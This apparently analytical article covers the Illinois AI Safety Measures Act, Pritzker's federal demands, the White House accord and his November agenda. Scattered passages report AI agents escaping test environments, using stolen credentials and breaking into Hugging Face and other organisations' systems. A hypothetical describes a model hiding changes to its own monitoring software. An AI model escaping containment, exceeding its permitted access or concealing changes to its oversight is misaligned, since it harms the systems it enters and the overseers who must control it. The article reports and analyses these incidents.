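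The act appears to contain a drafting mistake. Its public records exemption for whistleblower reports cites Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Until legislators correct this, someone could argue that the exemption does not apply.

### Registration, penalties and starting dates

Large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. According to the bill text the General Assembly sent to Pritzker, they must file a disclosure statement each year with their addresses, contacts and main owners, and pay a share of the program's running costs. The agency can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a valid statement.

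Only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties, which go through the courts. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about risk, skips the audit, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework faces up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million in revenue, and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they have duties under the act but face none of these fines.

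The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when the rules on registration, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection begin. Dougherty gives the date as 1 January 2028, but only the framework and audit requirements begin in 2028. Large developers therefore have to summarize in 2027 the assessments they make under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. They should already have one, because California has required it since January 2026.

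### One developer's year

Suppose a San Francisco company has $4 billion in annual revenue and a frontier model on the market at the start of 2028. In January it renews its Illinois registration, hires an auditor and publishes its framework, which is mostly the one it wrote for California. The company promises in the framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons and to have an outside laboratory repeat the tests before release. By the end of March it sends the state its first summary of the year on in-house risks.

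In April the company releases a new model. The outside laboratory is busy, so the company relies on its own tests, which violates its framework. Its transparency report must state how much outside evaluators were involved, and falsely crediting the laboratory with a test there would be another violation.

An AI company must report to Illinois within 72 hours if, for example, it finds that a model working on its code has been hiding changes to the software that monitors it, and concludes that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The requirement applies even if nobody has been hurt. New York has the same deadline, while California allows 15 days.

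In July a safety engineer uses the anonymous channel to complain about the April release. The company sends the engineer monthly updates, and the directors read about the complaint at the end of the quarter. In October the auditor delivers a report identifying the missing outside test as a material departure, and by November the report is on the company's website.

The attorney general can then sue for up to $1 million, or 0.025 percent of the company's revenue. The published finding could cost the company more than that, because breaking its own framework is also a violation in California and New York. The Illinois audit would give the attorneys general there evidence of the violation, which their own laws do not require the company to produce.

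### The federal safe harbor

A developer can also comply with the act by following a federal standard. Under Section 17, the Illinois emergency agency decides, in consultation with the attorney general, which federal law, regulation or guidance document qualifies.

To qualify, a federal standard must have incident reporting rules that are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois or stricter, although the reports need not go to the state. It must aim to detect or reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. It must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The state's own audit does not directly cover incident reporting, so the agency would have to use some judgment.

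A developer that wants to use a qualifying federal standard declares this to the agency. It then complies with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets the federal rules, and breaching those rules violates Illinois law. If the federal government stopped enforcing the standard, the Illinois attorney general could still sue. The agency must update its list if a federal standard no longer meets the conditions.

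If Congress passed a law requiring 72-hour incident reports and yearly audits, the company in San Francisco could probably follow that law alone. If the federal law required the reports but not the audits, it would not qualify, and the company would have to comply with both it and the Illinois law. Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. That review would not meet the audit condition, but the firm's lawyers think a federal framework with audits, incident reports and risk assessments could qualify.

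The safe harbor partly addresses the complaint about duplicate rules. It is more favorable to companies than an ordinary federal floor, but it applies only while the state act is in force. If Congress preempted the act, the federal standard would apply whether or not Illinois considered it equivalent.

### California and New York compared

Illinois took most of the law's text from two earlier laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. All three define frontier models, large developers and catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. The table lists the main differences.

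| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Third-party audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
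| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act, if the standard requires audits |

Two published accounts of the New York law do not match its amended text. Dougherty writes that it requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough, but the amended act has no audit requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds a condition that a frontier model must have cost more than $100 million in computing, but the amended definition has no such condition.

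New York's law was originally stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures and adopted California's revenue test. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, a date the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped that requirement. Illinois does require audits, and it allows much less time to prepare for them.

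California protects whistleblowers more strongly than Illinois does. If an employee there shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The Illinois section on frontier developers has no such rule.

The act also bars Illinois cities and counties, including Chicago, from regulating frontier models. Pritzker signed it, but he objects to federal preemption of the act itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the ban on local regulation among the act's distinctive features, though California similarly overrides local rules on catastrophic risk.

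### Three states as a national standard

Illinois legislators hoped the act would help create the national standard that Congress had not created. They estimated, Dougherty reports, that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market. Crowell & Moring concludes that the states have created "essentially a national framework" without federal action.

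The 40 percent figure is the legislators' own, but the argument does not really depend on it, because a law in one large state could have much the same effect. Developers generally sell the same model across the country. When a company publishes a safety framework for California, people in Ohio can read it too, and if an Illinois audit leads the company to test its models properly, its customers in Ohio also benefit.

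OpenAI also makes this argument publicly. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), calls the process "reverse federalism", in which states agree on safeguards while the federal government works toward a national standard. This description fits the law's definitions and reporting duties well, but it fits the audit less well because only Illinois requires one.

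A standard of this kind is also incomplete. Ohio's attorney general cannot enforce it, and incident reports go confidentially to offices in the three states. The standard is unstable too. Connecticut Senate Democrats (2026) responded to the Illinois law by urging their legislature to "enact stricter public safety requirements for AI developers" in 2027. If other states each add a duty, companies will have to follow the strictest rule on every point, and the common baseline will become the patchwork that the industry fears. Congress could prevent this with a single national law, which could also end the three-state standard.

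### The case against the act

Most of the recorded opposition in Illinois concerned the audit requirement. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee in May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association also considered the requirement premature. The center calls that argument weak, replying that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and that the law will itself encourage the growth of auditing expertise and standards.

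The critics' case on timing is stronger than this reply allows. Latham & Watkins expect few qualified auditors in the short term, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. How far the worry about subjectivity holds depends on what the developer has promised. An auditor doesn't need a national standard to check whether an outside laboratory repeated a test. A promise to apply "appropriate" protections is much harder to judge, and the act does not stop companies from putting such promises in their frameworks.

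Another objection is that regulation slows innovation and favors large firms, which can spread the cost over more revenue. Trump's executive order of December 2025 made a similar point about start-ups. The revenue threshold addresses much of this objection by exempting start-ups from the framework and the audit. The burden is a bigger problem for companies just above the threshold, since one with $510 million in revenue needs the same yearly audit as one with a hundred times as much. OpenAI and Anthropic may have supported the bill partly because they could absorb its costs more easily than a new rival, although they also take on its heaviest duties.

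Latham & Watkins thinks established developers that already comply with California and New York law will need no significant new spending for more than a year. The cost of the audits after that is unknown, and so is any effect on the pace of research.

The sponsors see safety and innovation as compatible. Senator Mary Edly-Allen wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats, and also praised AI's promise for medicine and science. Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which brought enormous benefits and real risks, and governments made them safer without banning them.

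The comparison supports regulating AI better than it describes this act. Governments set safety standards that cars and aircraft must meet before anyone can sell them, whereas Illinois lets each AI developer write its own standards. Wisor would like outside evaluators to go further and judge whether a model is ready for release.

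## Pritzker's September demands and the White House accord

Two months after Pritzker signed the Illinois act, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned and warned that AI companies were endangering everyone. Pritzker responded with a list of demands for Washington, a television interview and a new state advisory body. At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary safety pledge that created no new legal requirements.

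### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety, and were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than any human, and self-improving AI would help to build its own successors. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press story *'Gambling with our lives'* (Fortune, 2026).

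Coxon also wrote that some people who work on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, then about four years away. Reed (2026), *Pritzker asks feds to regulate AI amid growing concern; Trump not convinced*, from the news service The Center Square, gives a looser version in which the danger is the end of civilization "in a decade". The Associated Press wording allows much less time and makes clear that Coxon was reporting what others in the field believe.

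Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and he gave up his equity in Anthropic to leave, as Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*. That doesn't fit well with skeptics' long-standing suspicion that AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products seem powerful. He told Mills, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

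The worry is real among people who know the models well, and some of them will voice it even when doing so harms them. Their agreement is weaker evidence about the date, since colleagues at one company share much of their information and many of their assumptions.

Firmer evidence that developers were losing control of some models came from the companies. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week OpenAI admitted that its own AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken in with stolen credentials. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) traces the behavior to reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers reward a model for achieving a goal and penalize it for failing.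 A model trained this way can learn to take reckless steps to finish a task.

The Illinois act's whistleblower section would probably not have covered a researcher like Coxon, who took a general warning straight to the public.

### Three requests to Washington

Within a week of the resignation, Pritzker released a list of requests to the federal government. As Reed summarizes it, Pritzker wanted:

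- a ban on lobbying against regulation by AI companies and "big tech";
- congressional hearings on AI safety;
- a coordinated federal plan for continuing AI development safely.

Hearings are the easiest of these to get, because a committee can hold one without passing a law or getting the president's approval, and Democrats will run the committees from January. Committee members can question executives under oath about incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but a hearing cannot force the executives to change anything.

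The coordinated plan addresses Coxon's complaint. If one company delays a model to test it longer, its rivals gain ground, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would prefer to slow down. A rule that binds every developer removes that reason. Coxon had called for the industry to coordinate, whereas Pritzker wanted the government to take charge, which would require a willing administration or a new law.

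The lobbying ban is the weakest request. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which includes lobbying. A rule that let companies argue for regulation but not against it would also favor one side of a political debate, which courts are especially unwilling to allow. Congress can make lobbyists register and disclose their spending, but it almost certainly cannot forbid them to oppose a bill.

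Illinois's own experience also weakens the case for the ban. Zimmermann (2026) notes in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI had openly endorsed Pritzker's bill before it passed. The ban would not have affected them, but it would have silenced the technology companies whose trade groups opposed the audit requirement, and part of their case was reasonable.

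### The interview of 20 September

Pritzker expanded on his demands in an interview with Jonathan Karl on ABC's "This Week". According to ABC News' *Gov. Pritzker* (2026), he called AI "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons" and urged Congress to make federal regulation a top priority. He said, "You can't do this state by state," and argued that the effort had to be national and international, "especially together with our allies".

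Pritzker accused the Trump administration of letting the industry's leaders regulate themselves, and called that a mistake because "there are breakouts that they don't control". He wanted to keep AI from getting out of control, not to stop it altogether.

Pritzker also declined to support a ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed after Coxon's posts. He said a ban was "not going to happen" because AI already exists.

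That is a poor argument against the ban Sanders wanted, which would have prohibited a kind of AI much more powerful than today's. The existence of today's models doesn't prove that governments couldn't stop more powerful ones from being built. Pritzker's own comparison to nuclear weapons supports the opposite conclusion, because governments have agreed to limit their testing and spread even though the weapons have existed since 1945.

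A better argument would be that a ban is hard to enforce. Inspectors can look for uranium enrichment plants, but a data center training a forbidden model looks much like one doing ordinary work. A ban in the United States also would not bind China, the competitor that American officials worry about most. Pritzker's call to work with allies does not solve this problem, because China is not an ally.

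### How the demands fit his defense of state laws

In November Pritzker asked Congress to leave the Illinois act standing, although his statement that "you can't do this state by state" could also come from a trade group that wants Congress to override the act.

The two positions are compatible because Pritzker and the industry object to state-by-state regulation for different reasons. Companies complain of too many rules, some of which a federal ceiling would remove. Pritzker complains that a state's power doesn't reach far enough. Illinois can fine a developer, but it cannot negotiate with other countries or police a model that a company sells only outside the state. A federal floor would extend protection to the whole country without changing the Illinois act.

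ABC's account of the interview does not include that distinction, so the remark could be used against him. Four days later, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul was more careful. He and 25 other attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI immediately and to maintain the states' ability to oversee the industry. They wanted experts in model safety to lead federal oversight of testing, using consistent benchmarks, and the government to investigate incidents and publish its findings. People free of the pressure to maximize profit would make the critical safety decisions.

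Their letter is the best September statement of the position Pritzker took in November. They also ask for considerably more than his own law provides, since Illinois receives incident reports in confidence and leaves release decisions to the company that profits from the model.

The nuclear comparison is harder to reconcile with a defense of state laws. States have no say over nuclear weapons, and federal law bars them from setting their own radiation safety standards for nuclear power plants. If AI belongs in the same category, the obvious model is exclusive federal control, the strictest form of ceiling preemption. The comparison also makes the Illinois act look weak, because a nuclear plant cannot operate without a federal license, while Illinois requires no approval for a new AI model.

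Pritzker probably meant the comparison to describe how bad the worst case could be, not how governments should regulate. If so, it doesn't contradict the act he signed in July, but it does commit him to wanting something much stronger from Congress than a national copy of that act.

### The Illinois AI Cabinet

On 22 September Pritzker signed Executive Order 2026-07, which established the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Cabinet, a purely advisory body. The governor's press release, reprinted in Miller (2026), *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards*, presents it as a response to "the lack of federal action" and to the resignation of "yet another whistleblower".

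The Cabinet's work falls into four areas. It is to:

- recommend policies on AI safety, risk management and regulation to state agencies;
- prepare the state for AI incidents that could hurt residents, and study new incidents for lessons;
- develop ways to protect public buildings, water systems, schools and state information systems from AI-driven threats;
- assess whether its proposals are feasible, how long they would take and what could go wrong.

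The second and third areas fill a gap in the July law. The act requires companies to report certain incidents to the state, but someone in Illinois must then know how to respond. If an AI agent got into a city's water controls, a company's published safety framework would do little to help the operators on duty.

Outside experts are to sit on the Cabinet with senior leaders from eight state agencies: the departments responsible for technology, public health, commerce, and financial and professional regulation; the state police; the utility regulator; the environmental agency; and the emergency management agency. The emergency management agency also administers the AI Safety Measures Act, so any advice on incidents should reach the officials who receive the reports.

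Pritzker had not chosen the outside members when he signed the order, but promised to announce them in the coming weeks. The press release mentions experts from academia, law, ethics and governance "and more", which leaves room for AI developers but doesn't name them. Developers know more than anyone about how their models fail, but if included, they would be advising the state on whether to make them pay for those failures.

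Pritzker also told the Cabinet to evaluate several possible regulations. Illinois could make tax incentives, permits or operating approvals for data centers depend on safety standards, and could address the load that data centers put on the electric grid. It could also write AI safety standards into state contracts and adopt strict liability for harm caused by AI.

Some of these would be unusually hard for Washington to block. Even the federal law that Trump proposed in his December 2025 order would largely have spared state rules on data centers and the states' own purchases of AI. A contract condition need not regulate the industry, because Illinois would be acting as a customer that refuses to buy from a developer without, say, a recent outside audit. The state's leverage is limited by how much AI it buys, and a large developer could decide to do without the business.

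### The strict-liability question

Under ordinary negligence law, a person harmed by a company has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. American courts have long applied strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and does $20 million of damage to a hospital's computer systems. The developer shows that it followed the industry's best practice and that nobody had foreseen this kind of escape. In a negligence case, the hospital would probably lose and bear the whole cost. Under strict liability, the hospital would have to prove only that the agent caused the damage, and the developer would owe $20 million. The maximum fine for a first violation of the Illinois act is $1 million, and it goes to the state.

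Strict liability suits AI partly because nobody yet agrees on what reasonable care means for a frontier model. A negligence trial could turn into a long contest between experts over that question, which a rich developer is well placed to win. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to settle it. The developer also has a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of, because it pays for the harm if they are missing.

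The first difficulty is causation. If a developer trains a model, another company builds a product on it and a customer gives the product a reckless instruction, a strict-liability law has to specify who pays for the harm. If the developer always pays, the others have less reason to be careful. Developers might also withhold useful models, or stop offering them to hospitals and other customers where mistakes are expensive. Liability also works badly for the largest harms. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence once damages pass that point.

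Pritzker has not endorsed strict liability. The order only raises the question of whether it is an appropriate mechanism, but that reopens a subject Illinois legislators left out of the July act. A strict-liability law would be more vulnerable to federal preemption than a purchasing rule, because it would apply to developers across the industry and could cost them far more.

### Trump's reply and the renaming of AI

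Trump disputed the premise of Pritzker's demands. Asked about the warnings, he said the United States was leading China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". Reed quotes him as saying that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". By 20 September he had called fears about AI a "hoax" and announced an "AI Force", which ABC News describes as an effort to speed up the industry's growth.

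Trump and Coxon agree that there is a race, which Trump sees as the reason to keep going and Coxon as the reason companies cut corners. Trump's argument depends on the danger being small, since there would be little benefit in winning a race to build something uncontrollable. He offered no evidence in these remarks that the danger is small, and by then three leading American developers had disclosed that their models had gone beyond their permitted limits.

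On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He also called on Congress to write the new term into law (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The new name doesn't change any company's duties or the definitions in state laws, but it does make the debate harder to follow. Sanders uses "superintelligence" to mean a future system that could escape human control, while the federal government now uses the word for software as ordinary as a spam filter. An opponent could now misleadingly describe his proposal to ban superintelligence as a ban on all AI.

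### The White House accord

On the day of the renaming, Trump brought the leaders of the industry to the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories:

- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google;
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic;
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta;
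- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI;
- Elon Musk, for xAI;
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the chipmaker.

The document is two pages long, including a signature page. In it, the companies agree that anyone training and deploying frontier models should have "four layers of controls and auditing".

**Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. This monitoring includes risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

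A separate internal team tests whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and whether the company has fixed the problems found.

**An outside check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.

**Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. The committee must make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

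The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. This partly provides the coordination Coxon had asked for, but the companies run it themselves, and Pritzker had wanted a federal plan.

The pledge about hacking was clearly a response to the summer's incidents. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. The pledge is hard to reconcile with Trump's view that the fears are a hoax. He signed a document that treats AI-assisted biological and chemical threats as risks worth monitoring.

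Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance promoted the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On ABC nine days earlier, Pritzker had criticized self-regulation, the approach the accord adopted.

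### Who checks, and what follows a breach

The table sets each pledge beside the nearest duty in the Illinois act.

| Pledge in the accord | Who checks it | Nearest duty in Illinois | Who enforces it, and the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor models and prevent unintended hacking | The company's own team, an outside auditor and the board committee | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million |
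| Have an internal team test the controls | The board committee | Carry out the internal checks promised in the framework | Attorney general; the same fines |
| Use an independent auditor or evaluator | The board committee | Hire an independent auditor every year | Attorney general; the same fines |
| Give a board committee oversight of safety | Nobody outside the company | No board committee required | None |
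| Meet other companies to set standards | The companies themselves | None | None |

A company that breaks any of the five pledges faces no legal penalty under the accord. It could be embarrassed if the breach became public, and it might displease the president. The accord covers only developers that signed it, whereas the Illinois act covers every company that meets its thresholds and offers models in the state.

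In substance, the accord is sometimes more demanding than the Illinois act. Its auditor checks whether the controls work, which is closer to what the public wants to know, while the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer kept its own promises. The accord also addresses unauthorized hacking directly. Under the Illinois act, a developer would probably not have had to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face to the state, because nobody was hurt, unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

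But even a well-designed audit is of limited use when the company can choose its auditor. Mascellino's summary of the accord includes no schedule for the outside check, no test of the auditor's independence and no duty to publish the result. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN addresses this weakness in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which calls for rules on auditors. Sullivan argues that a credible audit market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. A quick, lenient audit costs less and is more likely to produce a clean report, so without minimum standards the careless firm tends to win the contract.

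Sullivan's firm sells audits and would benefit from such rules, but the argument still holds. It also applies to Illinois, although the state act at least sets some rules on the auditor's independence and competence.

Board oversight has a similar problem. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. An internal team can't help if executives ignore it, so the accord adds a board committee that could overrule a chief executive who wanted to release a model too soon. But the committee's members belong to the company's board, and a founder with a majority of the votes can replace them.

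State law could give the accord some of the force it lacks. If Google or Meta copied the four layers into its published safety framework, a state attorney general could sue the company for failing to follow them. The risk of a lawsuit also gives the companies a reason to leave the pledges out of their frameworks.

The accord is not a federal law, so it does not relieve the signatories of any state duty. It is also unlikely to qualify for the Illinois safe harbor, because it does not appear to meet the safe harbor's conditions on audits and incident reports.

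That could change if Congress turned the pledges into law. The signatories acknowledged in the accord that codifying the measures may eventually make sense, but they did not commit to a date or to supporting any bill. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied, writing on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

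## The November agenda and its AI proposals

Five weeks after six technology companies signed the voluntary accord, Pritzker asked Congress to make AI safety work compulsory. The request is a small part of the Day One Agenda, which is mostly about health care, education and the cost of living.

### A list of about 200 proposals

Pritzker spent months on the agenda, according to an NBC News report that Miller reprints, and state agencies supplied much of the material. The agenda is 75 pages long, so each proposal gets a little over a third of a page on average, enough to name a policy and argue for it briefly but not to draft a law.

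Szalinski describes the plan as an attempt to reverse many Trump administration policies that Pritzker believes harm Illinois, and most of the proposals highlighted in the State of Illinois Newsroom's press release fit that description. Pritzker wants Congress to repeal the 2025 cuts to Medicaid and food assistance, restore staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and return the Department of Education to full capacity. He also wants Congress to refund unlawful tariff payments and allow year-round sales of gasoline with 15 percent ethanol, which would help Illinois farmers. None of the release's nine highlights on health and human services or ten on education mentions AI.

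In the release, Pritzker renews older calls for AI guardrails, universal health care and comprehensive immigration reform "in addition to these policy priorities". Congress is unlikely to finish the latter two by spring. Pritzker told NBC News that he left comprehensive immigration reform off the list of 200 because it was complex and needed longer discussion. AI regulation is also complex, but he included a proposal for it in the plan. The place of AI guardrails in the release suggests that he doesn't expect Congress to take up AI regulation first.

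Pritzker wants Democrats to move with what NBC News called "Trump-like speed", as quoted in Political Wire's *JB Pritzker Rolls Out a Day One Road Map for Congress* (2026). His model is January 2025, when Trump issued a burst of executive orders. Congress cannot issue executive orders, but if it has the votes it can repeal a recent cut fairly quickly, because the earlier law supplies the wording. AI safety has no comprehensive federal framework to restore, so Congress would have to decide who must test what, and who checks, before it could vote.

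### The presidential reading

In *Pritzker pitches policy playbook for Democrat-controlled Congress*, Reed (2026) compares the agenda to Project 2025, the program conservative groups wrote for the next Republican president before the 2024 election. When a reporter suggested the name "Project 2029", Pritzker responded by talking about the next six months and said the agenda "isn't about beating up Donald Trump". He called it "a practical road map for governing".

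His spending before the election fits both explanations. Moore (2026), in *‘Ready for the Fight’*, reported in September that Pritzker had launched a $20 million super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It backed Democrats in House districts that Trump had won. Such spending gains a future presidential candidate allies around the country. A governor who wants Congress to pass 200 proposals also needs allies in Congress, and some of the new members may now feel obliged to consider his proposals.

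The AI request would help Pritzker in a campaign even if Congress ignored it, because he could point to the law he signed in July and blame Washington for doing less. But he was already asking for federal AI rules at the July signing, and a document written mainly for a campaign would probably have emphasized AI more so soon after Coxon's warning.

### Assessment, testing and monitoring

According to Capitol News Illinois's summary of the agenda's AI passage, carried by WTTW News, Pritzker wants a federal "digital protection framework" with three action points. Two concern privacy laws and efficient data centers, and the third would establish federal requirements for AI risk assessment, testing and monitoring. The summary does not define these terms, but AI developers already use all three.

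In a risk assessment, a developer judges what harm a model could do, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Testing means running the model to see what it does, for instance by asking it to break into a practice network. Monitoring means watching the model while people use it, to catch misuse or unexpected behavior in time to respond.

Suppose a developer is worried that its next model could break into hospital networks. In the assessment, the developer decides to add protections before releasing any model that can do this unaided. Testers then give the model a copy of a hospital network to attack, and it gets in on three of 50 attempts. The developer adds a filter that blocks such requests, and the testers try again and fail. Two months after release, the monitoring team finds a customer who has worked out how to get past the filter, and closes the customer's account.

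Each step makes up for a weakness in another. An assessment without tests is mostly guesswork. Tests cover only the situations testers think of, and the customer in the example thought of one they had missed. Monitoring can catch such a case, but only once the model is in use, which could be too late if the customer is making a biological weapon.

The point at which monitoring must begin is therefore important. A rule that required monitoring only after release would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July after escaping from a testing environment.

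Federal requirements of this kind could go well beyond the Illinois act, which lets developers choose their own tests and decide which results should stop a release. If Congress specified the tests, companies could no longer choose easy ones. But if Congress only required companies to have a testing program, the largest developers would have little new to do because they already test their models.

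Even the stronger version falls short of what Pritzker implied in September, when he compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear weapons. A developer could meet all three requirements without asking the government for permission to release a model.

### What the request leaves open

As Capitol News Illinois reports it, the AI point leaves four large questions unanswered.

- **Which developers?** The requirements could cover only large frontier developers, as the heaviest state duties do. They could also reach every company that sells AI software for hiring or medical diagnosis, which would mean thousands of businesses and a very different law.
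- **Which agency?** The Federal Trade Commission knows how to punish false claims about safety, but judging whether a model could help make a pathogen takes other skills. A new agency could hire the right people, though it would need time and money to start.
- **What penalties?** Without any, the requirements would be close to the White House accord. Congress would also have to decide whether people harmed by a model could sue a developer that skipped its tests.
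- **Are outside audits required?** Developers could assess, test and monitor their own models and report that all was well.

A federal standard without independent audits would not qualify for Illinois's safe harbor. Pritzker's three requirements do not include audits, so they could add to the duplication the industry complains about. He could have reduced it by asking for audits as well.

The request is vague enough that a law requiring only that five companies file a two-page statement each year about risk, testing and monitoring would arguably satisfy it. Some vagueness is normal in a list of 200 proposals, and congressional staff would write the bill in any case.

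### What the condition permits

Pritzker's condition has two halves, building on state leadership and not overriding it, and only floor preemption clearly satisfies both.

| What Congress might pass | Effect on the Illinois act | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| A federal minimum, with a clause preserving stricter state laws | Stays in force, and Illinois can strengthen it | Yes |
| A federal standard that does not mention state laws | Courts decide whether the two conflict | Uncertain |
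| A ban on new state laws that spares existing ones | Stays in force, but Illinois may be unable to amend it | Only on a narrow reading |
| A federal ceiling | Loses any duty that goes beyond the ceiling | No |
| A moratorium on enforcing state laws | Illinois cannot enforce it for some years | No |

Both halves of Pritzker's proposal are necessary because people who want a single national law also talk about building on the states. An opinion article in the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, describes the Illinois act as an example of states "building the foundation and momentum for federal action". Congress could build on the act by copying it into federal law and then forbid states to go further, which the second half of Pritzker's proposal rules out.

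A ban on new laws is the hardest case, because it would spare the acts that states have already passed. But legislators will need to amend the Illinois act, and not only to make it stricter. For example, they need to correct a wrong cross-reference in the whistleblower rules, and they may want to raise the computing threshold once it covers models that are probably harmless. If a federal law stopped Illinois from passing new AI rules, a company could argue in court that an amendment counted as a new rule. Pritzker would do better to ask Congress to protect the states' power to legislate as well as the laws they have already passed.

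### One strong law, or a floor

Representative Daniel Didech prefers one robust federal law on catastrophic risk, which fits his earlier position on AI policy. In a December 2025 statement that IPM Newsroom published, he wrote that some parts of AI policy suit a uniform federal framework, while others "reasonably reflect state-level judgment based on local ...".

The distinction makes sense because a pathogen made with AI in Ohio can kill people in Illinois, so safety rules for frontier models affect people in every state. Whether a community college may replace a teacher with a chatbot is a more local matter. On this view, Congress could take over catastrophic risk and leave most other AI law to the states. Pritzker wants state law to survive in both areas.

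The best argument for Pritzker's position is that federal officials might not enforce a new AI law. Until January 2029, they will work for a president who has called fears about AI a hoax. If they did nothing, a federal law that barred stricter state rules could leave nobody else able to act. If the law set only minimum standards, the attorneys general of Illinois, California and New York could still enforce their own states' laws.

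Congress could meet part of that concern without a floor. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 set national rules, overrode inconsistent state ones and let state attorneys general sue companies that broke the federal rules. A similar AI law would give companies one set of rules and let Illinois enforce them. It would not meet Pritzker's condition, because the state could not add its own duties, but Didech might well accept it if the federal duties were strong.

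### Republicans and advocacy groups

No Republican leader appears to have responded specifically to the AI request. When Trump signed his December 2025 order, he said companies would not invest if they needed approvals from 50 states, according to Beecher Local's *Trump outlines AI order, calls Pritzker ‘totally unreasonable’* (2025).

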